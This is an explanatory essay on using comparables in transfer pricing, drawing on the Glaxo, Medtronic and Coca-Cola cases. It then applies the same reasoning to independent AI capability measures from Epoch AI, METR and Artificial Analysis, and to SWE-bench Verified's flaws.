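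Some deals are poor comparables even though independent firms made them. A bankrupt competitor's liquidation prices, for example, are a poor guide to prices in normal trade. The regulation also normally excludes a deal that a company made largely to create a comparable. In its example, a maker of farm machinery sells 95% of its output to its own subsidiary and the rest to an outside firm, partly to establish a convenient price. Although the outside sale is real, the company has chosen the evidence used to test its own price. The same concern arises when an AI developer decides which rivals' scores to publish beside its own.

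The authority then adjusts the remaining comparables for differences that would materially affect the result. Payment terms are among the easier differences to adjust for, because interest rates are public and few people would dispute that later payment is worth less. If independent buyers pay $100 after 90 days but the subsidiary pays at once, and the annual interest rate is 8%, the equivalent immediate price is about $98.

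An adjustment for volume discounts can become unreliable when it goes far beyond the order sizes in the data. The US regulation describes a manufacturer that offers independent customers 2% off orders of 20 units and 5% off orders of 100. Its parent company buys 60 at a time. Sixty is halfway between 20 and 100, so a discount of 3.5% is reasonable. If the parent bought 1,000 at a time, extending the same line would give a discount of almost 39%, which would not be credible without further evidence.

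A tax authority should adjust for a difference only if it can measure the effect well enough to improve the comparison. Otherwise, it may still use the comparable, but the result becomes less reliable. It should leave out comparables that are much less reliable than the others, since they would widen the range without adding much information.

### From a list of results to a range

Independent firms rarely all earn the same profit, so the authority usually gets a range of results. Under US rules, the authority accepts the full range if the data are good enough that it has probably found every material difference and adjusted for it. Otherwise, it normally uses the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

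Suppose a distributor with sales of $200 million reports an operating profit of $2 million, a margin of 1.0%. After adjustments, eight independent distributors have these margins:

1.8%, 2.4%, 3.0%, 3.4%, 4.0%, 4.6%, 5.5%, 7.1%.

The eCFR defines the 25th percentile as the lowest result with at least 25% of the results at or below it. If exactly 25% are at or below it, the authority averages that result and the next higher one. Two of the eight margins, exactly a quarter, are at or below 2.4%, so the lower end of the range is the average of 2.4% and 3.0%, or 2.7%. Six of the eight are at or below 4.6%, so the upper end is the average of 4.6% and 5.5%, or 5.05%. By the same rule, the median is the average of 3.4% and 4.0%, or 3.7%.

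The distributor's 1.0% is below the range. The authority may adjust it to any point in the range, but ordinarily chooses the median when it uses the interquartile range. At the median of 3.7%, the distributor would have earned $7.4 million, so the authority adds $5.4 million to its taxable income. Adjusting only to the bottom of the range would have added $3.4 million.

Under this rule, a distributor that reports a 2.7% margin faces no adjustment, but one that reports 2.6% can expect the authority to raise its margin to 3.7%, adding $2.2 million of income. A company that knows the comparables therefore has good reason to aim for a margin just inside the range. The adjustment also depends on which firms are on the list. Without the distributor that earned 1.8%, the median would be 4.0% and the adjustment $6.0 million. Without the one that earned 7.1%, the median would be 3.4% and the adjustment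 $4.8 million.

This example uses a single year, but the comparable profits method generally calls for at least three, because one bad year may be bad luck. In an example in the eCFR, a distributor loses $4,600 in the year under review but has made an average profit of $20,000 over three years. That average falls within the comparables' range of $19,760 to $34,840, so the authority doesn't adjust the distributor's profit. If the three-year average had been zero, the authority would have raised the distributor's profit for the year under review to the median of the comparables' results for that year.

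### Records and the burden of proof

An authority can't carry out a functional analysis from public accounts, so the company has to keep records and hand them over. The OECD recommends three sets of documents. A master file describes the whole group, including its products, markets, supply chain and main risks. A local file covers one country's subsidiary and its dealings with the rest of the group. A country-by-country report shows the group's income, profits and taxes in each country. A company should also be able to explain how it set its prices.

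Records made at the time of a deal are especially useful when prices move. If two subsidiaries trade oil at the market price, they could wait to see how the price changed and then claim they made the deal on whichever date suited them. The OECD allows the tax authority to accept the company's pricing date if reliable evidence, such as a contract, supports it and the companies' conduct is consistent with it. If the company has no such evidence and the authority can't establish the date another way, the authority may use the shipment date instead, so a company with poor records can lose its say over a date that affects its tax.

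The United States also limits when a company can correct its own transfer prices. A company that realises its prices were not at arm's length may report corrected results on a tax return filed on time, even if they reduce its taxable income. It may not use a late or amended return to reduce its taxable income in this way.

According to the OECD, the tax authority bears the burden of proof in most countries. It may have to produce initial evidence that a price is not at arm's length, but it can still require the company to provide its records. In some countries, the company bears part of the burden. The OECD thinks the fairness of either arrangement depends on the rest of the system, including penalties and rights of appeal.

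Under the US regulation, a tax authority may propose an adjustment based on a single comparable price, without first establishing a range. The company can then defeat the proposal by finding more comparables that are equally reliable and showing that its result lies within their range.

If the distributor's country adds $5.4 million to the distributor's income and the factory's country does not subtract the same amount from the factory's income, the group pays tax twice on that money. Under the OECD's model treaty, the factory's country has to make the matching reduction only if it agrees with the new figure. In talks between the two governments, the one that made the adjustment has to justify it both in principle and in amount.

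## Why comparables lead to disputes

A tax authority can calculate the range in minutes once it has a list of comparables, but agreeing with the company on what belongs in the list can take decades. Bloomberg's *Medtronic Ruling Shows Risks of ‘Check-the-Box’ Transfer Pricing* (2025) describes comparability as the crux of transfer pricing cases. A comparable may lack something important that the tested company has, the two sides may want to compare different things, or they may disagree about which firms are similar enough.

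### Circumstances the comparable lacks

In the early 1990s, Glaxo Canada bought ranitidine, the active ingredient in its ulcer drug Zantac, from a Swiss company in the same group. It paid between $1,512 and $1,651 per kilogram, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court sides with GlaxoSmithKline in tax battle with Ottawa* (2012). Two Canadian makers of generic drugs, Apotex and Novopharm, paid independent suppliers $194 to $304 per kilogram. Mondaq's *Canada's Supreme Court Releases First Transfer Pricing Decision in GlaxoSmithKline* notes that their ranitidine was chemically identical. The Canadian tax authority concluded that Glaxo Canada had overpaid, and reassessed its taxes for 1990 to 1993.

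Comparing prices is harder here than it looks, because Glaxo Canada also paid its parent a royalty of 6% of net sales for a licence to use the Zantac trademark and the patent on ranitidine. Zantac sold for more than generic ranitidine, and the generic makers had no right to the name.

In 2008 the Tax Court of Canada considered the ingredient purchase on its own and largely sided with the tax authority. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2010. It reasoned that without the licence, an independent company in Glaxo Canada's position could not have sold Zantac and would have had to enter the generic market against two established rivals. Such a company might well have accepted an expensive ingredient as a condition of getting the licence.

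The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously agreed in 2012 that the lower court should have considered the licence and the purchase together. Justice Marshall Rothstein wrote that comparisons with the generic makers "do not reflect the economic and business reality of Glaxo Canada", at least without adjustment (quoted in CHEManager, 2012).

The size of the adjustment was still unsettled. Glaxo Canada paid a royalty and also paid at least $1,208 more per kilogram than the generic makers did, and nobody had established how much of that difference was a payment for the licensed rights. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the Tax Court and pointed to evidence that independent distributors had also chosen to buy ranitidine from a Glaxo supplier instead of a generic one. Those distributors were better comparables than Apotex and Novopharm, but the parent dictated the price to them too. Their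 willingness to pay shows that the whole package was worth having, but it is weak evidence of the right price for the ingredient.

Glaxo's explanation also carried a risk for the company, because if part of the ingredient price paid for patents and a trademark, Canada might tax that part as a royalty. The two sides settled on confidential terms in January 2015, more than 20 years after the last disputed tax year, so no court ever determined the amount of the adjustment.

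### Choice of method

Medtronic, a medical device company, makes pacemakers and other implants in Puerto Rico. Its subsidiary there pays the US parent a royalty on sales in return for using the company's technology. A higher royalty moves profit from Puerto Rico to the mainland. In December 2010 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, told Medtronic that it owed $957.6 million more in tax for 2005 and 2006. It raised the claim to $1.36 billion in 2014, as reported in the Star Tribune's *A partial win for the IRS in long-running tax dispute with Medtronic*.

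Medtronic wanted to compare prices, arguing that the royalty from a past patent license to an outside company, Siemens Pacesetter, showed what an independent firm would pay. The IRS wanted to compare profits instead. It proposed giving the Puerto Rican factory the same return on assets that independent medical device makers earned, and giving the parent the rest.

Chief Judge Colloton (2025), in *Medtronic, Inc, etc. v. CIR*, gives the share of profit that Puerto Rico would keep under each approach:

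| Source of the figure | Royalty on wholesale price | Puerto Rico's share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the IRS and Medtronic on the 2002 tax year | 44% for devices, 26% for leads | 44.4% |
| Tax Court's first decision (2016) | 44% for devices, 22% for leads | 45.9% |
| IRS proposal at the second trial | Depends on the profit comparison | 12–14% |
| Tax Court's second decision (2022) | 48.8% for both | 31.3% |

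The highest share in the table is more than three times the lowest, even though everyone examined the same factory over the same two years.

The Tax Court's first decision relied on the Pacesetter licence, with adjustments. In 2018 an appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, sent the case back because the Tax Court had not adequately explained why the two licences were comparable. After a second trial, Chief Judge Kerrigan abandoned the earlier conclusion in *Medtronic, Inc. and Consolidated Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2022). Pacesetter had received only patents, while the Puerto Rican factory also received the know-how, trade secrets and regulatory approvals it needed to make and sell the products. An expert for the IRS calculated that Pacesetter had averaged a 29% profit margin on products using the licensed patents, compared with Medtronic's 54% on its own products.

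But the Tax Court rejected the IRS's comparison as well, because the five companies the IRS had chosen made simpler products alongside life-sustaining implants, which belong to the most strictly regulated class of medical device. The court then built its own method. It used the Pacesetter royalty as a starting point for rewarding the parent's research, used the IRS's profit comparison to reward the factory's manufacturing, and divided the remaining profit between the parent and the factory.

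In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected that too. Colloton explained that a licence that fails the test for a comparable can't be used as the starting point of another method. US rules allow adjustments for differences in the circumstances of two licences, but the licensed property must have similar profit potential. The court also found that the Tax Court had been too strict with the IRS's five companies, because comparing operating profits does not require the firms to make the same products.

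The Tax Court now has to settle several questions of fact, including how much the factory risked having to pay for faulty implants. The IRS's expert put that risk at about $25 million, and Medtronic's expert put it at $220 million to $235 million. Four earlier recalls had cost the factory between $117 million and $324 million. The court also has to decide how much time and money Medtronic would have needed to make the products elsewhere, because an independent partner would not have to give a large share of the profit to a factory it could easily replace.

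That November, the Eighth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Court Denies Medtronic Bid to Rethink Transfer Pricing Case* (2025). The court had rejected Medtronic's preferred method and revived the IRS's, but it did not say that the IRS's figure was right.

### Choice of comparables

Coca-Cola's US parent owns nearly all of the company's brands, formulas and patents. Foreign subsidiaries make concentrate and sell it to bottlers, most of them independent, who turn it into drinks. For 2007 to 2009, Coca-Cola divided the profit using a formula from a 1996 settlement with the IRS. Each concentrate plant kept a profit of 10% of its sales plus half of the remaining profit. A plant with $100 of sales and $60 of profit would keep $10 plus half of the other $50, or $35, and the parent would get $25.

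The IRS decided that this left too much profit with the plants. It calculated independent Coca-Cola bottlers' operating profit as a percentage of the assets they used, and allowed seven of the plants the same return on assets. It assigned the remaining profit to the parent, whose income rose by more than $9 billion over the three years. Judge Lauber of the U.S. Tax Court upheld the comparison in *The Coca-Cola Company & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2020).

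Scott Newlon, the IRS's economist, had found 508 bottlers as possible comparables. He removed those that mainly bottled other companies' drinks, were controlled by Coca-Cola or lacked adequate accounts, which left 18. He later added six more. Coca-Cola argued that bottlers were the wrong kind of company to use, but it did not challenge the search or the figures.

Coca-Cola said its plants had paid for years of consumer advertising abroad and so, in substance, owned valuable brand rights that weren't on any balance sheet. One of its experts calculated that marketing costs were 30% of the plants' net revenue but only 20% of the bottlers'. The judge was not persuaded because, except in Brazil, the plants did no marketing. Other parts of the company ran the advertising, and the parent charged the cost to the plants' accounts. He noted that experts can use financial ratios to support different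 conclusions, depending on which ratios they pick and how they adjust them.

Bottlers and concentrate plants differ, and the judge examined how each difference would affect profits. The largest bottlers had ten-year contracts, most had a territory largely to themselves, and they had to win and keep thousands of shops as customers. The plants sold to customers that the parent assigned to them. The parent could also close a plant or move its production elsewhere, and did so at least 18 times between 1986 and 2009 without paying compensation. An independent firm in the plants' position would probably have earned less than a bottler. The comparison therefore favoured Coca-Cola, so even an imperfect comparable was enough to show that the plants had earned too much.

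The size of the gap also helped the IRS. The plants' revenue exceeded their costs by about 57%, whereas two of Coca-Cola's own experts had used 8.5% as a normal mark-up for this sort of manufacturing. Newlon also compared the plants with 996 food and drink companies around the world. The Irish plant's return on assets was 215%, higher than any of theirs. The interquartile range for the original 18 bottlers was 7.4% to 31.8%. A different selection of bottlers could have moved the benchmark considerably without bringing it near 215%.

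The IRS had claimed about $3.4 billion in tax. The bill came to about $2.7 billion, partly because the judge gave Coca-Cola credit for dividends the plants had already paid. Interest raised it to about $6.0 billion, according to Coca-Cola's statement *U.S. Tax Court Enters Decision in Ongoing Dispute*. Coca-Cola paid and appealed. If the IRS applies the same method to later years, the company could owe a further $14 billion, so Revell (2026), in *Coca-Cola takes its fight with the IRS to federal appeals court*, puts the total at stake at $20 billion.

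The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal on 25 June 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up* reports that the hearing focused more on whether the IRS should have warned Coca-Cola before dropping the old formula than on the bottlers. Coca-Cola's lawyer pointed out that the IRS still accepts the formula for 11 of the company's 18 plants. The government replied that the record contains no evidence on whether those 11 resemble the other seven, so the fairness argument also depended on comparability.

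Coca-Cola is also relying on a ruling that the manufacturer 3M won against the IRS in October 2025. That case concerned royalties that Brazilian law did not allow a subsidiary to pay, and Brazil is one of the two countries that account for most of the Coca-Cola adjustment. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has urged the court not to follow the 3M ruling.

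### Missing and secret comparables

Some disputes would arise even if both sides chose their methods and comparables in good faith, because suitable data don't exist or only one side can see them.

A famous brand or an important patent is valuable largely because nobody else may use it. Its owner rarely licenses it to outsiders, so there is seldom an independent price. The U.S. Tax Court adds that such assets are hard to value because their worth is difficult to separate from that of the rest of the business, and because their profits bear no reliable relation to what they cost to create. Comparable deals do sometimes exist. Amazon once built a website for an unrelated company with all the features of Amazon's own site, and in an earlier case the court accepted that deal as a comparable.

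A tax authority can avoid the problem by testing only the simpler company, as the IRS did with Coca-Cola, unless both companies own something unique. If both do, the authority has to split the profit between them, and independent firms' results offer little guidance on how.

Disputes also arise when a tax authority uses secret comparables, which are confidential tax returns from private firms that publish no accounts. Some of these firms may be better comparables than any public company. But a company that receives a tax bill based on an unnamed competitor's margin can't check whether the competitor does the same work, bears the same risks or had an unusual year. Under the OECD's guidelines, using such data is unfair unless the authority can disclose enough for the company to defend itself and for a court to review the result. Removing the names helps only if there are many firms, because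 a company in a small industry may recognise its rival from the figures. Using Coca-Cola's bottlers as comparables avoided this problem because the IRS required audited accounts, which both sides' experts could examine.

Many countries also have few independent firms that publish usable accounts, so their tax authorities often have to borrow comparables from abroad, and profits vary a great deal between regions. Newlon's Latin American bottlers had a median return on assets of 34.3%, compared with 16.7% for bottlers outside Latin America and East Asia. For a plant with $100 million in assets, the choice between these benchmarks changes the estimated profit by $17.6 million. Newlon could use a separate Latin American benchmark because he had six bottlers there, but an authority in a small country may not find one.

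A large country can also have too few comparables if a few companies dominate an industry. In 2005 and 2006, Medtronic and two rivals accounted for most of the market for implants that regulate the heartbeat, and Medtronic had no US competitor in devices for deep brain stimulation.

### Using later results to judge an earlier price

Suppose a company sells the patent on an untested drug to its own subsidiary. It estimates a 10% chance that the drug will earn $1 billion and a 90% chance that it will earn nothing. If we ignore the delay before any money arrives, the patent is worth $100 million. The drug then succeeds. The tax authority suspects the company knew that the drug's chances were better than 10%, but the company holds nearly all the evidence about what it knew.

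The OECD has a rule for hard-to-value intangibles, which are assets that had no reliable comparables and highly uncertain future income when a company transferred them. The tax authority may treat the later results as presumptive evidence that the original price was wrong. The company can rebut this by producing its original forecasts and showing that it took reasonable account of the risks, or that something unforeseeable made the results differ from the forecasts.

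The authority has to work out what independent firms would have paid with the information available at the time, so it may not simply replace the $100 million with $1 billion. If the company's own scientists had estimated a 30% chance of success, the right price was $300 million. If 10% was a reasonable estimate, the company was lucky and owes nothing more.

One success is weak evidence against a 10% estimate, but a record of many estimates is much more informative. If a company sold 20 such patents, each with a claimed 10% chance of success, about two should succeed. If the estimates were right and the outcomes independent, the probability of eight or more succeeding would be less than one in a thousand.

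The rule has limits that protect companies from endless revision. It doesn't apply if the difference between forecasts and results would change the original price by 20% or less. In this example, the authority would leave the price alone if the revised figure fell between $80 million and $120 million. The rule also doesn't apply if the countries concerned had agreed on the price in advance, or if results stayed within 20% of the forecasts for the first five years of sales to outsiders.

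The United States has a related rule that allows periodic adjustments based on actual profits. The IRS has used it to increase the income of Meta, Facebook's parent company, for 2017 to 2019. Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* reports that Meta objects that the Tax Court valued the same assets by a different method in 2025, and accuses the IRS of seeking a "do-over". Later results can expose a dishonest forecast, but using them can leave a company unsure for years whether its price will stand.

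### Agreeing in advance or between governments

A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by negotiating an advance pricing agreement, in which it and the tax authority settle the method, the comparables and the main assumptions before the deals take place. The agreement usually covers a few years. If only one country signs, the other can still challenge the price, so companies with a lot at stake often seek an agreement with both governments.

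Negotiations can take years and require the company to reveal much about its business. They also take up the time of expert staff who could otherwise do audits for the authority. The companies that volunteer may not be the ones that most need scrutiny.

Coca-Cola and Medtronic both had agreements with the IRS but still ended up in court over years that the agreements did not clearly cover. Coca-Cola's 1996 settlement covered only 1987 to 1995, although it promised relief from certain penalties if the company continued to use the agreed formula. The IRS did not challenge the formula in the next five rounds of audits, but then rejected it. Medtronic reached an understanding with the IRS about its 2002 tax return, but the two disagreed about how it applied to 2005 and 2006.

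If one country has raised a company's taxable profit, the company can use the mutual agreement procedure in tax treaties to ask the two governments to negotiate so that they don't tax the same income twice. Most treaties only require the governments to try to agree. The OECD's model treaty allows the company to demand arbitration if the governments haven't settled the case after two years, but many countries have not accepted that clause. The company doesn't take part in the negotiations, and a government may be unwilling to depart from a figure that its own courts have approved.

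OECD statistics show that transfer pricing cases closed in 2023 took an average of about 32 months, compared with the organisation's target of 24. Other disputes under tax treaties took about two years. About three-quarters of all procedures that ended that year fully resolved the dispute. That is a respectable record compared with the cases of Glaxo, Medtronic and Coca-Cola, but the OECD counts time only from when the company asks for help, which may be years after the deal.

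### Fixed returns for routine work

Governments can also skip a new search for comparables in simple cases. Under a safe harbour, the authority accepts any company whose profit meets a published figure. For example, the OECD allows a 5% mark-up on the cost of routine support services, such as bookkeeping, that one part of a group provides to another. The company saves the cost of a study, and the authority can concentrate on larger risks.

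The published figure will be too high for some companies and too low for others. If companies can choose whether to use it, those for which it is too low will take it and the rest will ask for an individual assessment, so the government loses revenue. If they can't choose, some will pay too much. The other country may also reject the figure, and then the group pays tax twice on part of its profit.

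The most ambitious scheme of this kind is the OECD's Amount B, published in February 2024, which countries could choose to adopt from 2025. It covers companies that buy goods from their own group and distribute them wholesale without owning valuable brands or patents. A table gives each distributor a return on sales of between 1.5% and 5.5%, depending on its industry and on its assets and running costs relative to sales. The OECD derived the table from the results of independent distributors around the world, so comparables still determine the return, but nobody has to search for them in each case.

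For a distributor with sales of $200 million, the lowest return in the table would mean a profit of $3 million and the highest $11 million. The two sides can no longer argue about individual comparables, though they can still argue about whether the distributor is routine enough to qualify. Countries that have not adopted Amount B don't have to accept its results. The scheme also excludes companies with unique assets, which are the hardest cases.

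### The case for and against the arm's length principle

Critics argue that the principle fails in the cases that involve the most money. Groups like Coca-Cola and Medtronic earn high profits because they own things that no independent firm has. In Medtronic's case, 15 years of litigation and two trials have not settled whether nearly half of the profit or about an eighth should be attributed to the factory. Only large companies and well-staffed tax authorities can afford such disputes, which puts poorer countries at a disadvantage.

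Defenders reply that a group's subsidiaries should be taxed like the independent firms they compete with, and that a worldwide formula would bring its own disputes about how to measure sales, assets and payroll. Companies would also have a reason to move whatever the formula counted. Defenders can also point to the Coca-Cola judgment, where ordinary bottlers were a good enough benchmark to show that the concentrate plants' profits were far too high, without anyone having to know what the brand was worth.

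Both arguments have merit because they concern different tasks. Comparables are good for estimating what routine work should earn and for exposing large departures from it, but they are much worse for dividing the profit from something unique. Some critics would therefore use comparables only for the routine return and divide the remaining profit by formula.

Coca-Cola and the IRS had roughly this kind of arrangement in the formula that set aside 10% of sales and split what was left equally. It prevented disputes for many years, but it also let the Irish plant earn a 215% return on its assets for mixing ingredients to the parent's instructions.

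## The independent data that exist on AI capability

The IRS could test Coca-Cola's profits because independent bottlers had audited accounts. The nearest equivalent for AI is the test results that a few outside organisations publish. Epoch AI, a research group, collects benchmark scores and combines them into an index. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business customers, has its own index. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, sets abstract puzzles that most AI models have found much harder than people do. The United States government also runs tests through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as does the United Kingdom government through its AI Security Institute.

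| Source | Who produces the scores | Models covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch runs some tests and collects other results | Mostly leading public models | Grants and commissioned research |
| METR | METR | Selected leading models, a few before release | Donors; developers supply free access |
| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Public models from many developers | Subscribers and other customers |
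| ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Mostly leading public models | Donors and sponsors |
| CAISI | Government staff | American and Chinese models, some before release | US taxpayers |
| AI Security Institute | Government staff | Leading models, some before release | UK taxpayers |

Epoch's database needs the most care because it mixes Epoch's own results with results from other sources. A score copied from a developer's announcement would still be the developer's claim, so anyone who wants independent data has to check where each score came from.

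Developers also support some of this work. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method for Epoch AI's index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and members of its safety team helped write it, according to Epoch's *Overview* of the index. Epoch has full rights over the index. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and usage credits from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It produced 12 of its 15 listed evaluation reports in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. Such ties matter less for a test that anyone can repeat than for one that depends on a developer's cooperation.

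Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, with the same prompts and scoring rules. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Software grades some of the answers, and AI models grade the rest. In the largest office-work test, the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own family of models. This spreads any favouritism across the judges' model families, but only one judge decides each point, so the other two can't outvote a biased one.

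### One scale from many benchmarks

Two models have often taken different tests, and a test that was hard two years ago may be too easy to separate today's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with both problems by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. If C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is

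1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

The same formula can give the chance that a model solves a single task of difficulty D. When C equals D, that chance is 50%. The slope, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles from ARC Prize, the slope is 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

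Models that have never taken the same test can be compared if another model has taken both of their tests. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 150. Model Y takes both. It scores 73% on the easy one, so its capability is 140. It scores 27% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above Y's capability, or 150. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 150, the same as X's.

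An error in Y's results would also change Z's rating. If Y had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 62%, its true capability would be 135, and the hard benchmark's difficulty and Z's capability would both be 145. Epoch has far more data than this example (the index draws on 41 benchmarks) and estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, so one odd result distorts the estimates less. Contamination that affected most models on the same benchmark would be harder to notice.

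The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. For every other model, it publishes an average of the plausible values and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The interval allows for random variation in scores and for models that have taken few tests. It doesn't allow for a poor test setup that lowered a model's scores on every test, or for a model having been trained on the test questions. The rating also doesn't measure how uneven a model's abilities are, so two models can both rate 150 although one is much better at programming and the other at visual puzzles.

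Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected benchmark scores, which can be used to check a developer's claim. Suppose outside tests put a model at 150 and its developer reports 95% on ARC-AGI. The expected score is 72%, and 95% would be normal for a model at about 159. Epoch's method allows the amount of noise to differ between benchmarks and to shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 points for a model expected to score 50%, it is about 9 points for one expected to score 72%. The developer's figure is about two and a half standard deviations above the expected score, before allowing for uncertainty about the 150. A regulator could reasonably ask for the details of the test.

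A weighted average is easier to understand than a fitted index, but its scores from before and after a change in the tests can't be compared. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis upgraded three of the tests in its average, removed one and changed the weights. In August, it replaced its judges, which raised scores slightly, and ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. It has since moved to version 5.0.1, so current scores are not comparable with that 63. Epoch can add a new benchmark to its fitted index and keep scores comparable, as long as some models have taken both the new benchmark and the old ones. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, based largely on internal benchmarks, and its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

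### How long a task a model can complete

METR expresses capability in working time, which is easier to understand than an index value of 150 for anyone who doesn't know the scale. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model's own working time is usually several times shorter when it succeeds.

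METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It runs each model six times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

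METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

In the equation ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t minutes, α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, p is one half when log₂ t is 7, so the 50% time horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1.39 and log₂ t is about 4.7, so the horizon is about 26 minutes. A developer could truthfully advertise this model as able to do two-hour tasks, but a customer who needed it to succeed four times out of five could use it only for tasks of up to about 26 minutes.

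A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs on the same task are therefore less informative than they seem. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a version of METR's method that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%.

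METR's error bars leave out some uncertainty about how long tasks take people, because the calculation treats each task's length as known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that including this uncertainty widens the error bars by 14%. A systematic error in the timings could matter much more. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be 4 hours or 23. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

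The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. Horizons are therefore better evidence of whether one model is ahead of another, or whether progress has sped up, than of whether a given model can do a day's work.

Equal ratios between time horizons can reflect unequal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For several models with horizons in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. This affects older models more than current ones, whose horizons are far longer, but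 nobody knows whether tasks that take weeks include another range of nearly equal difficulty.

The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR's testers and models both start without the background knowledge an employee would have, and they get clear instructions and a definite test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons Naam inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is imperfect because the horizons were converted from an index rather than measured by METR, employees may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, and the internal figures come from the developers. Still, gaps this large make it unsafe to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an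 office.

### Why reference data wear out

A test stops being informative once most models do well on it. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 20 index points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5%, and one 30 points above it should score 99.8%. Ordinary noise can hide that difference of 1.3 percentage points. Near the middle of the curve, the same 10-point gap in the index changes the score by nearly 50 percentage points. Epoch leaves a model out of its index unless the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so it needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to rate the strongest models. ARC Prize, for example, is on its third set of puzzles.

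SWE-bench Verified became less useful for other reasons too. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies a set of automatic tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers widely used it to advertise their models' programming skills. In February 2026 the company stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could score points by remembering answers. OpenAI had also audited 27.6% of the tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions.

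OpenAI has a stake in how the benchmark is judged because it competes on these scores, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as well. There is also evidence that solutions can pass the tests without being good enough for the projects to accept. In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but these reviewers decide what goes into the software.

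Models can now do most of METR's tasks, so the tasks no longer give precise estimates for the newest models. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that it still had relatively few that the newest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator could not have used this estimate to dispute a developer's claim of 8 hours or of 40, because both fall within the interval. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

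Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If a task takes a professional 100 hours and METR wants four attempts, it has to pay for 400 hours of work. A hundred such tasks would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, and AI models would improve while the work was being done. Estimating how long each task would take is cheaper, but it makes the results less certain.

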